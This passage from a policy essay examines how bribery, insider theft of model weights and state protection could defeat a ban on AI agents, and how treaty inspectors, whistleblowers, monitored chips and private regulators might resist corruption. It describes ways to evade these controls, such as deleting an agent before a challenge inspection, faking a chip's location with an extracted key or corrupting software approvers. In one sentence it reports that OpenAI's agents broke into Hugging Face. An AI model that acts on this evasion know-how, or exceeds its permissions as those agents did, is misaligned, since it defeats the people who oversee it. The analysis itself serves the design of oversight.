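A higher chance of discovery raises the price of each enforcer and also makes the violator less likely to enjoy the results. Raising that chance from 50 to 90 percent would therefore multiply the gain the violator would need by 45, while doubling the $5 million would only double it.

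The 6.4 percent in the first row is Karpoff, Lee and Martin's estimate, in *Foreign Bribery*, of the chance that a listed company that bribed foreign officials would be caught in any one year. Over five years, the chance is about 28 percent. They based the estimate on American enforcement actions and had to infer how many bribes went undetected. An official who took a bribe may also have faced a different risk from the company that paid it. A strict agent ban would presumably have a higher detection rate, but there is no evidence on how much higher.

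The larger sums also depend on investigators finding the money. If enforcers could keep their bribes even if caught, each would need only $4.5 million at a 90 percent chance of discovery. Bribing four would cost $18 million instead of $180 million, and the violator would need to gain $180 million instead of $1.8 billion. Even certain discovery would not raise the bribe above $5 million a person. Investigators may find it hard to recover a bribe paid into a foreign account or given as a well-paid job for a relative.

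### What a banned agent might earn

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, used AI agents in 2026 to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant. The rewrite took about three and a half months, and the new program has more than 800,000 lines of code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents." *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub put the AI cost at around $120,000 and his own time at three weeks, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and his figures leave out the time of the colleagues who helped him.

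If the team had been five engineers at $300,000 a year each, the old method would have cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. The new one cost about $137,000, including Toub's three weeks at the same rate. The saving is therefore between $1.4 million and $2.9 million.

The figures for a second rewrite are similar. Jarred Sumner took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust using agents. Willison (2026) gives an estimated AI cost of $165,000, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner as saying that a small team would otherwise have needed a year. Sumner also has an interest in the result, since he works for Anthropic and used its model for much of the job, as he disclosed in Bun's announcement (2026).

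A company saving at GitHub's rate would need 14 to 29 such projects to gain $40 million, the amount that makes bribing four people worthwhile at even odds. A large software company might have that many, but it is much less likely to have the at least 600 needed to gain $1.8 billion.

But GitHub's rewrite might be legal under an agent ban. An engineer directed it, and the team moved one component at a time and submitted each change separately, which is close to Drexler's idea of an AI service. If the law allowed such a rewrite, an illegal agent that worked without supervision would save a company only the engineer's three weeks, worth about $17,000. The company would need about 2,300 such projects to gain $40 million.

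The illegal gain from a single project could therefore be $17,000 or $2.9 million, depending on how the law distinguishes a service from an agent. This definition matters more than any other assumption about the violator, and unlike most of the others, it is one lawmakers can choose. If the ban is narrow and permits supervised work, violators have little to spend on bribes. Broadening it protects better against mislabelled agents but makes each violation more profitable.

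An agent could also be useful across a whole business. If a company has yearly costs of $10 billion and an agent cuts them by 2 percent more than the best legal services can, the company gains $200 million a year. One year's gain would easily justify bribing four people at a 50 percent chance of discovery. At 90 percent, it would do so only if the four could keep their money.

Companies seldom pay out everything they gain in bribes. Karpoff and colleagues found that officials received an average of 17.8 percent of the value of the benefit. In the 427 concluded foreign bribery cases that OECD (2014) examined, bribes averaged 34.5 percent of profits where the figures were known. These shares of the $200 million would be $36 million and $69 million, which are more than the $20 million that four people would need at even odds but far less than $180 million. The shares are averages from past deals,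 though, and a company with no other way to keep its agent running might offer much more.

### Inspectors

A bribed inspector can give a violator a clean report, which protects the site until the next visit. The violator then has to pay again, and if a different inspector comes, it has to offer the bribe to someone it doesn't know.

A company risks exposure each time it offers an inspector a bribe. If one inspector in ten would report the offer, a company that approaches a team of four has a 34 percent chance of being reported before any of them has done anything for it. If a new team comes every year for five years, the company has to approach 20 people, and the chance rises to 88 percent. For a company that could lose its business, this risk may matter more than the price of the bribes.

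The risk of offering a bribe to an honest inspector matters less to a government. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, led the United Nations' search for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991 to 1997. He later said that Tariq Aziz, Saddam Hussein's deputy, had offered him $2 million to doctor his reports, according to a Telegraph article reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Saddam Tried to Bribe WMD Inspectors*. Ekeus refused, but Iraq was already under sanctions, so the failed offer did it little further harm. This is the closest precedent for an inspector under an agent ban, although it rests mainly on Ekeus's own account.

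The person who appoints the inspectors may be a better target for a bribe. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil under supervision while it was under sanctions, to pay for food and medicine. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, later examined the programme. Its *Third Interim Report* (2005) has a chapter on Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, which covers the solicitation of a bribe over the contract to inspect the oil.

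The inquiry also looked at Benon Sevan, who ran the programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*, the panel said it had evidence that Sevan had sought an oil contract for a friend's company, which earned $1.5 million from it. Sevan denied wrongdoing, and that report did not show that anyone had paid him. An official in his position can do more for a violator than any one inspector can, for example by hiring a careless inspection company or ignoring a critical report.

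### Cloud providers

A cloud provider that hosts a banned agent has to keep quiet for as long as the agent runs, so the payments would be regular, like the $800 a month in the Philadelphia bootleggers' ledgers. The arrangement could fail whenever an auditor asked a new question or an employee left.

Buying someone's silence for years costs more than buying a single favour. A technician who would lose $5 million if caught, and has a 20 percent chance of being caught each year, would need at least $1.25 million to stay silent for one year. If investigators would also seize all earlier bribes, the technician has more to lose each year, so the payment has to rise, reaching about $3.1 million in the fifth year. Five years of silence would then cost a total of $10.3 million, ignoring interest.

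That calculation assumes the technician can safely stop at the end of any year. If old records could still lead to an arrest, stopping would not remove the danger, and the customer could threaten to expose the earlier payments. The customer might then be able to pay less for the second year than for the first. Hong Kong's 1977 amnesty dealt with this problem by giving officers a safe way to stop.

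Junior staff may not be expensive to bribe. Customs officials appeared in 11 percent of the OECD's bribery cases but received about 1 percent of the bribe money. An employee of a cloud provider might sell one false record, as port workers in Antwerp and Rotterdam sold container codes. But an agent stays on the provider's machines, so the false record has to pass every later check, whereas cocaine leaves the port within hours.

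The provider's owners may not need a bribe, because the violator already pays them rent openly. The nearest parallel is the makers of industrial alcohol, whose honesty the Wickersham Commission considered the real safeguard against diversion. A large cloud provider would have more to lose from a conviction than those makers did, but it would also profit more from not asking what a well-paying customer was doing.

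### Lab insiders

Lab insiders could break an agent ban by helping their employer hide an agent or by copying the model weights for somebody else.

An agent stays hidden only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. If 40 people know and each has a 2 percent chance of telling the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 55 percent in the first year and 98 percent over five years. These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Only 2 percent of the OECD's foreign bribery cases began with a whistleblower, while about a third began when the companies or individuals reported themselves.

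The company could pay for silence through ordinary salaries and shares. Unvested shares deter theft, but they discourage reporting when the company itself is the violator, because an employee who reports the agent may destroy the shares' value. These employees would be in a similar position to officers of Mexico's Federal Security Directorate, whose superiors wanted the illegal business to continue.

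An insider would have to break the rules only once to copy the weights. The closest case is that of Shaun Bridges, the Secret Service agent who used a borrowed login to steal bitcoin from Silk Road. Like Bridges, the insider might not need anyone's help, and could look for a buyer later. But a government can sometimes recover stolen bitcoin, whereas arresting someone who has sold a copy of the weights doesn't get the copy back.

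If the buyer can keep the weights after the thief's arrest, the weights only need to be worth more to the buyer than the bribe. At a 90 percent chance of discovery, an insider who would lose $5 million if caught would need a bribe of $45 million, so a buyer who values the weights at $50 million would still pay. At the same chance of discovery, a company that had to bribe four such people to keep an agent running would need a possible gain of $1.8 billion. Even excellent detection is therefore a weak defence against copying unless it catches the theft before the weights leave the building.

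The buyer also needs enough computers to run the model. A private buyer, unlike a government with its own data centres, might still depend on a cloud provider to keep quiet for a long time.

### Where the comparison with alcohol and drugs holds

One reason to expect a repeat of Prohibition is the size of the gains from breaking the ban. The buyers would include some of the richest organisations in the world, and an agent that improves a company's decisions is worth more the larger the company is. Bootleggers' sales were limited by how much people would drink.

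Large, respectable companies pay bribes when it is profitable. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that 22.9 percent of listed companies with foreign sales ran a bribery programme for at least one five-year period between 1978 and 2010. On average, the projects they bribed for were profitable even after expected penalties. The OECD found that managers or chief executives had paid, approved or known about the bribes in more than half of the cases it examined, so the bribes were often company decisions.

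Governments strengthen the comparison with prohibition, because some may want agents for their armies or intelligence services, or to keep their companies competitive. A government can order its own inspectors to stay away without paying them. It can also protect a favoured company in return for access to the agent. Only outside inspectors would then stand in the way, and the government can bribe them or threaten them and their families. Honduras under Juan Orlando Hernández is a better precedent for this danger than Prohibition-era Chicago.

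The most capable AI systems, however, need large data centres full of specialised chips, whereas whisky can be made in any cellar. If there were 200 such data centres with ten enforcers each, the ban would need 2,000 enforcers, fewer than the 2,836 enforcement staff of the Prohibition service in 1930. A government could set aside $5 million for each enforcer, who would forfeit it if caught taking a bribe. The fund would hold $10 billion and cost about $500 million a year at 5 percent interest, which is a lot, but a group of rich countries could afford it. If enforcers who took bribes had a 90 percent chance of being caught and would also lose the bribe, the fund would deter bribes of up to $45 million a person.

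This advantage might shrink over time. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and chips keep improving, so enforcers would have reason to watch smaller sites too. Having few sites also makes each one more valuable to a violator. And smugglers have already hidden large numbers of AI chips, so a count of known data centres would miss some.

Millions of drinkers also resented the ban on alcohol. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people want AI agents only for their results, an argument similar to Drexler's. If legal services can deliver those results, few voters will campaign to repeal an agent ban.

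Shahidi and colleagues use "agent" more broadly than a ban probably would, and include research tools that might count as services. They note that an agent can keep trying after repeated failures and watch a market for long periods at little cost, which could make demand strong. They are unsure how much users would pay for this.

The lack of ordinary customers would leave fewer people to bribe, but it would also hurt enforcement by leaving fewer witnesses. Bootleggers had to let strangers know where to find a drink, and in William Kenyon's example a whole neighbourhood seemed to know about the three breweries. A company using an illegal agent for itself would not need to tell anyone outside the company.

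*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page published to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not want to cheat on a ban and would help enforce it to save their own lives. The same reasoning should apply to an inspector with children. Prohibition agents had no comparable motive, since none of them thought that one unlicensed brewery might kill everyone.

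Fear protects more against bribery when the enforcer thinks disaster is more likely. The page acknowledges that a state might be reckless enough to proceed if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose an inspector values her family's lives at $40 million and believes an illegal agent has a 5 percent chance of killing them. To her, that risk is equivalent to losing $2 million. In the example with even odds of discovery, it raises the smallest bribe she would accept from $5 million to $9 million. A one-in-a-thousand risk would add only $80,000. An inspector who thought death was nearly certain would refuse any sum.

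Fear would therefore deter corruption well if most enforcers shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and only weakly if they thought the danger was real but remote. A company that wanted to break the ban would look for an inspector who thought it was an overreaction, and fear would deter that inspector least. The page doesn't rely on fear alone, since it also calls for monitoring and accepts that signatories might have to use military force against a state that refused to stop.

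On balance, the comparison between prohibition and an agent ban is weak for street-level bribery, which needs many customers and thousands of small payments. It is much stronger for a few very large bribes, theft by insiders and governments that protect violators.

### How much leakage a ban could tolerate

A ban on alcohol can fail often and still do some good. The illness and violence alcohol causes are roughly proportional to how much people drink, so a ban that stops half the drinking may prevent about half the harm. The same reasoning applies to many drugs, although illegal markets add harms of their own.

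Some people who want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, think the ban would have to meet a much higher standard. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer compares weak rules with tax law, where multinational companies legally avoid perhaps 80 percent of the tax the law was meant to collect. The lawyer argues that society can tolerate this for taxes but not an AGI ban that is "80% avoided."

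Even 99 percent compliance could be too little. If each of the 200 sites has a 1 percent chance per year of hosting an illegal agent with an enforcer's help, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 percent. Keeping the chance of any such failure below 10 percent over ten years would require a yearly failure rate of about one in 19,000 per site. None of the anti-corruption reforms in India, Indonesia or Hong Kong came close to demonstrating that reliability.

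How much corruption a ban could withstand depends on how likely one illegal agent is to cause a catastrophe. At a 1 percent failure rate, the 200 sites would host about 20 illegal agents over ten years. The total risk of a catastrophe would be about 2 percent if each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, and 88 percent if each had a one-in-ten chance. Nobody has measured the chance for a single agent, and people who disagree about how much corruption is tolerable may be assuming different values for it.

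The effect of a bribe also depends on how long it keeps an agent running. If an agent would need to run undisturbed for a year to become dangerous, a ban could still prevent the danger when bribes hid the agent for only a month. Ordinary bribery investigations are far too slow to catch this in time, since the foreign bribery cases that concluded in 2013 had taken an average of 7.3 years. Inspectors would have to be able to stop an agent long before a court could punish anyone for hiding it.

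A ban could also exempt harmless systems. The lawyer recommends precise limits on dangerous AI capabilities, similar to the thresholds in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A threshold would leave fewer sites to watch and fewer people worth bribing. But companies would have a reason to build systems just below it, and to pay whoever measured them to report results just below it, as Gujarat's auditors did with the legal limit on pollution.

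The lawyer also warns that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and the foreign bribery figures support this. Karpoff and colleagues calculate that to remove the average profit from a bribe-related project, total penalties would have had to be 8.3 times as large, or the yearly chance of detection would have had to rise from 6.4 to 52.8 percent. Companies with more profitable projects would still have had a reason to pay bribes.

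## Proposals for verification that does not rest on one person's honesty

Where no affordable penalty deters every bribe, the designers of a ban can still try to ensure that bribing one person is not enough to evade it. Several research groups have published plans for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. These plans were written for limits on AI training or for rules on very large computing projects, but an agent ban would need many of the same inspectors, cameras and informants, so it matters who would have to be corrupt for each plan to fail.

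### A draft treaty with two sets of inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an article-by-article draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat fewer than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train.

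The draft restricts training and research, not agents as such. People could keep running existing models, and no article forbids letting one pursue a goal for weeks on its own. An agent ban would require checking that existing AIs are not doing dangerous work, which Scher and colleagues write is much harder than checking whether someone is creating a new one.

Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Governments would list the chips, with serial numbers where possible, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had overseen their destruction, so that a site manager couldn't report good chips as broken and sell them.

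Training runs above the lower limit would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A company would have to corrupt both to get an illegal run approved. But either inspector could extort the company by refusing to approve a lawful run.

| Safeguard in the draft | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Approval of a training run | The American and Chinese inspectors at the site, acting together |
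| Register of chips | The staff who compile it, if the people checking it miss or ignore the error |
| Exemptions for activities considered safe | The head of the technical body, unless the US or China objects |
| Interviews with researchers | The interviewees who know of the violation, if all of them lie well |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | The American or the Chinese government, acting alone |

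The weakest point is the last row of the table, "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. The treaty's Executive Council must approve each one, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The country has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time other countries may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. These measures would help catch someone smuggling out chips, but the owner of an illegal agent could delete it or send it elsewhere over a network in much less than 24 hours.

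The draft treaty protects against bribed inspectors by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort and requiring its technical body to give both countries everything it learns. An official who buried a report to help a Chinese company would still have to explain the underlying data to American analysts. The draft's fifteen articles contain no rules aimed specifically at bribery, such as requiring inspectors to disclose their finances or move regularly between sites.

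### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to expose a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

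These personnel-based methods depend on large groups being hard to keep silent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. But hiding an agent could take far fewer people than training a model, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of human witnesses.

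They also consider how an employee could report anything while the employer's government watches their phone and computer. They propose requiring companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the foreign verifiers control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not give an informant away. Staff could read their employer's declarations there, on a screen that neither side's representative could see, and say whether these matched what they knew.

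Informants could also receive money or asylum. Both can tempt people to make false reports, as rewards do in Polinsky and Shavell's model, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm an allegation independently. For example, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States later used in its case for invading Iraq. Scher and colleagues include asylum in their draft but mention cash only as an option, because governments may see it as paying their citizens to defect.

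Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible for governments to set up and ready in less than a year. They also expect both to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports the more cautious view. It broke a treaty the country had signed in 1972 and employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments got their first account from a senior insider only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If 30,000 workers had each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government about the programme, four or five would have done so within 15 years. Many of them knew only their own part of the work, and few could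 leave the country. A government hiding an AI agent could copy both precautions.

Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. The later draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That may make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but an engineer on a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of an official of that state.

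Both papers are mainly about governments that hide violations and employees who lie for them. Their main discussions of whistleblowers and interviews don't cover an interviewer who takes a bribe. A corrupt interviewer could sell an informant's name to the company or government the informant had accused. The draft treaty makes it a violation to reveal an informant's identity, but the informant may be in prison before that rule is enforced. Using two interviewers from rival states would make it harder to suppress a report, but two people would then know the name.

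### Why rival inspectors are harder to buy together

Suppose a company has to offer bribes to four people, each of whom would report the offer with probability 0.3. The chance that all four keep quiet is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so someone reports the company in 76 percent of cases.

This assumes that the four decide independently, but colleagues may share a boss, a grievance or a fear of the same gang. Suppose instead that in a share *c* of cases they all do the same thing, with a 0.3 chance that they report, and that they decide independently in the rest. The chance of a report is then

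0.76(1 − *c*) + 0.3*c*.

The table also shows the result for ten people.

| Share of cases in which everyone acts together | Chance of a report, four people | Chance of a report, ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 97% |
| 25% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 53% | 64% |
| 75% | 41% | 47% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Adding inspectors helps much less when they influence each other. If they act together in half of all cases, even an unlimited number of them would raise the chance of a report only to 65 percent. Their influence on each other can also make bribery cheaper. The earlier estimate of $20 million for four people assumed that the company paid each one separately, but if a commander can order all four to keep quiet, the company needs to pay only one bribe.

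Inspectors from rival states have different commanders, and a threat that works on one government's staff may not reach the other's. Suppose there are two American and two Chinese inspectors. Each pair always acts together, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting. The chance that at least one pair reports is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, compared with 30 percent if all four follow the same corrupt commander.

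Rival inspectors can be more reliable than merely independent ones, because a Chinese inspector who catches an American company offering bribes may earn a promotion at home. If this raises the Chinese pair's chance of reporting a bribe to 0.8, the chance that someone reports it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 86 percent.

Rivals may still collude if both governments want an exception. The US government could ignore an agent used by the Chinese army if China ignored one at an American intelligence agency. Each would have a reason to block inspections of the other's site, and neither would need to bribe anyone.

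Individual inspectors could collude against their governments' wishes, too. A rich company could pay both inspectors through different intermediaries, so that neither knew the other was being paid. Two people who spend years at the same remote data centre may also come to trust each other more than they trust their superiors, and could agree to split the proceeds of extortion. Moving inspectors regularly would make this harder, as would the random assignment and surprise rechecks that improved audits in Gujarat. Someone outside the inspectorate would also need to investigate its staff, as Hong Kong's commission did for the police.

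Baker and colleagues also mention that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. A suspicious government might find them easier to accept. But interviewers from a neutral country would have no government at home eager to reward them for exposing wrongdoing, so they might provide less protection than interviewers from a rival country.

### What monitored chips take out of human hands

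A cloud technician can delete a line from a log, and an inspector can leave one out of a report. Monitoring built into the chips is meant to prevent both. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software makes the chip record what it runs and sign the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature, but forging it requires the key.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by sending signed replies to signals from servers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from within 150 kilometres of the server. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed such replies. But as Scher and Thiergart point out, someone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location.

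Chip monitoring would give violators other people to bribe. The chip's maker usually decides which software secure boot will accept, so the employees who approve that software could accept a version that hides an agent. A designer could deliberately leave a flaw in the chip, and a factory engineer could alter the design before production. Verifiers could open a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design, but a violator could try to bribe the people who examine the sample.

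Some of these people would be hard to corrupt without others noticing. A specialist with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing design needs several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it.

Security researchers who find accidental flaws are a less obvious target. Baker and colleagues report that companies with reward schemes rarely offer more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw, and a company with a profitable illegal agent could easily pay more. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's hardware security components. A flaw in the hardware itself can be impossible to repair after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a government might leave a known flaw in place for years.

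Centralised approval also makes each corrupt employee more valuable, because bribing whoever approves the software could open every site that uses those chips, while bribing an inspector opens only one. Requiring several approvals is a partial remedy. If seven people hold approval keys, at least five must agree, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700. But three corrupt keyholders are enough to block an urgent security update until somebody pays them, and the chance of at least three is 2.6 percent.

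Chip monitoring has a more basic limit for an agent ban. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run a finished model but cannot efficiently train a large one together. This physical restriction needs little human judgement once in place. But an agent is a finished model that somebody is running, so it would work normally over the slow connections.

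Signed records could confirm which model ran and what instructions it received. Someone would still have to decide whether those instructions made it an agent or a lawful service, and that person would be worth bribing. A small agent might also escape the records, because the draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and Baker and colleagues' plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

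### Regulators that companies choose

Governments may not have enough experts to make such decisions. Hadfield and Clark (*Regulatory Markets*, 2026) propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators to find ways of meeting them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government would audit the regulators' results. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies the regulators would oversee.

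Competition might lead regulators to develop better tests, as Hadfield and Clark hope. But it could also reward the most lenient regulators, as it seems to have rewarded lenient auditors in Gujarat when factories chose and paid their own.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how the government should pay private regulators. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. Companies see its choice, then decide whether to develop AI safely.

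Paying the regulator only when it catches a violation can discourage it from testing. Suppose good testing costs the regulator $1 million per company. If the testing deters every violation, the regulator is paid nothing and loses $1 million on each company. It would do better to skip the testing, but then companies would have no reason to comply.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government discovers that they missed a violation. With a fee of $2 million, a careful regulator makes $1 million after paying for its checks. A careless one keeps the full $2 million if the government doesn't discover what it missed, so the scheme discourages carelessness only if the government would discover more than half of the missed violations.

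Bova and colleagues' model is about effort, but this example can also include a bribe. If a company pays the regulator $10 million to be careless and the regulator can keep the money, the fee would have to exceed $11 million even if the government discovered every missed violation. The scheme could therefore encourage better testing but still fail to prevent bribery by a company with a large illegal profit to protect.

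California has begun to build a system of private AI verifiers. In September 2026, the state's governor signed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so a company with an illegal agent would presumably not take part.

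Stan also gives an example of a company paying for an investigation of itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated using $400,000 worth of AI credits that OpenAI paid for. The funding did not stop METR from publishing embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But an evaluator that needs the company's credits for its next inquiry has a reason not to offend it. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would remove that pressure.

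The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responds to a White House agreement on AI by asking who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from rules that excluded cheaper competitors.

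### What nuclear inspectors can find

Governments already let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites. Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, they declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it and check the layout of the buildings. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency also has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals on equipment and containers. If an inspector falsely reported that nothing had moved, the cameras and seals could show that the report was wrong.

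This works for sites that inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that for secret sites, the agency depends heavily on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. An earlier inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments gave inspectors greater powers after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite regular inspections.

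Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used system. That is encouraging, but only a few governments are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems, and successful violations might still be secret. The record also provides little evidence about bribery, because Baker traces the earlier failures to a system that was not looking for secret sites, and even honest inspectors could have missed those.

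Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that AI inspectors would lack. A cloth wiped across a wall can pick up traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has been removed. An agent leaves electronic records, which its owner may be able to alter or delete.

Intelligence agencies give some protection against corrupt inspectors, because a violator who has bribed everyone at a site may not have bribed a foreign government's spies. But an agency may keep quiet about a violation to protect a source or an ally, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has found nothing or is hiding something.

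The link with intelligence can also make governments less willing to admit inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Governments can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. The draft AI treaty would similarly let the inspected country approve the team for a challenge inspection. A government could use that power to exclude spies or the inspectors who were hardest to fool.

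### When a government protects the violation

A government that wants an illegal agent can move it to a military data centre. The draft treaty lets these sites give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. The government can also treat whistleblowers on its staff as traitors.

Rival inspectors and foreign spies may still discover the agent, but other governments would then have to decide how to respond. Under the draft, they could impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy the chips by force. A formal finding by the Executive Council would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so a finding against either is unlikely. Other countries could act without one, but they might be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power's data centre.

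North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The UN imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The draft AI treaty would require a departing country to give a year's notice and either hand over its larger groups of chips or make them unusable. A government that had already decided to cheat could avoid these requirements by staying in the treaty and cheating secretly.

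Scher and colleagues discuss a stronger measure that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would each install switches in the other's data centres and could shut those centres down permanently. Either government could then stop a known agent without an air strike. But the people who controlled the switches would also have enormous power to extort, and a government could still run its agent on hidden chips without a switch.
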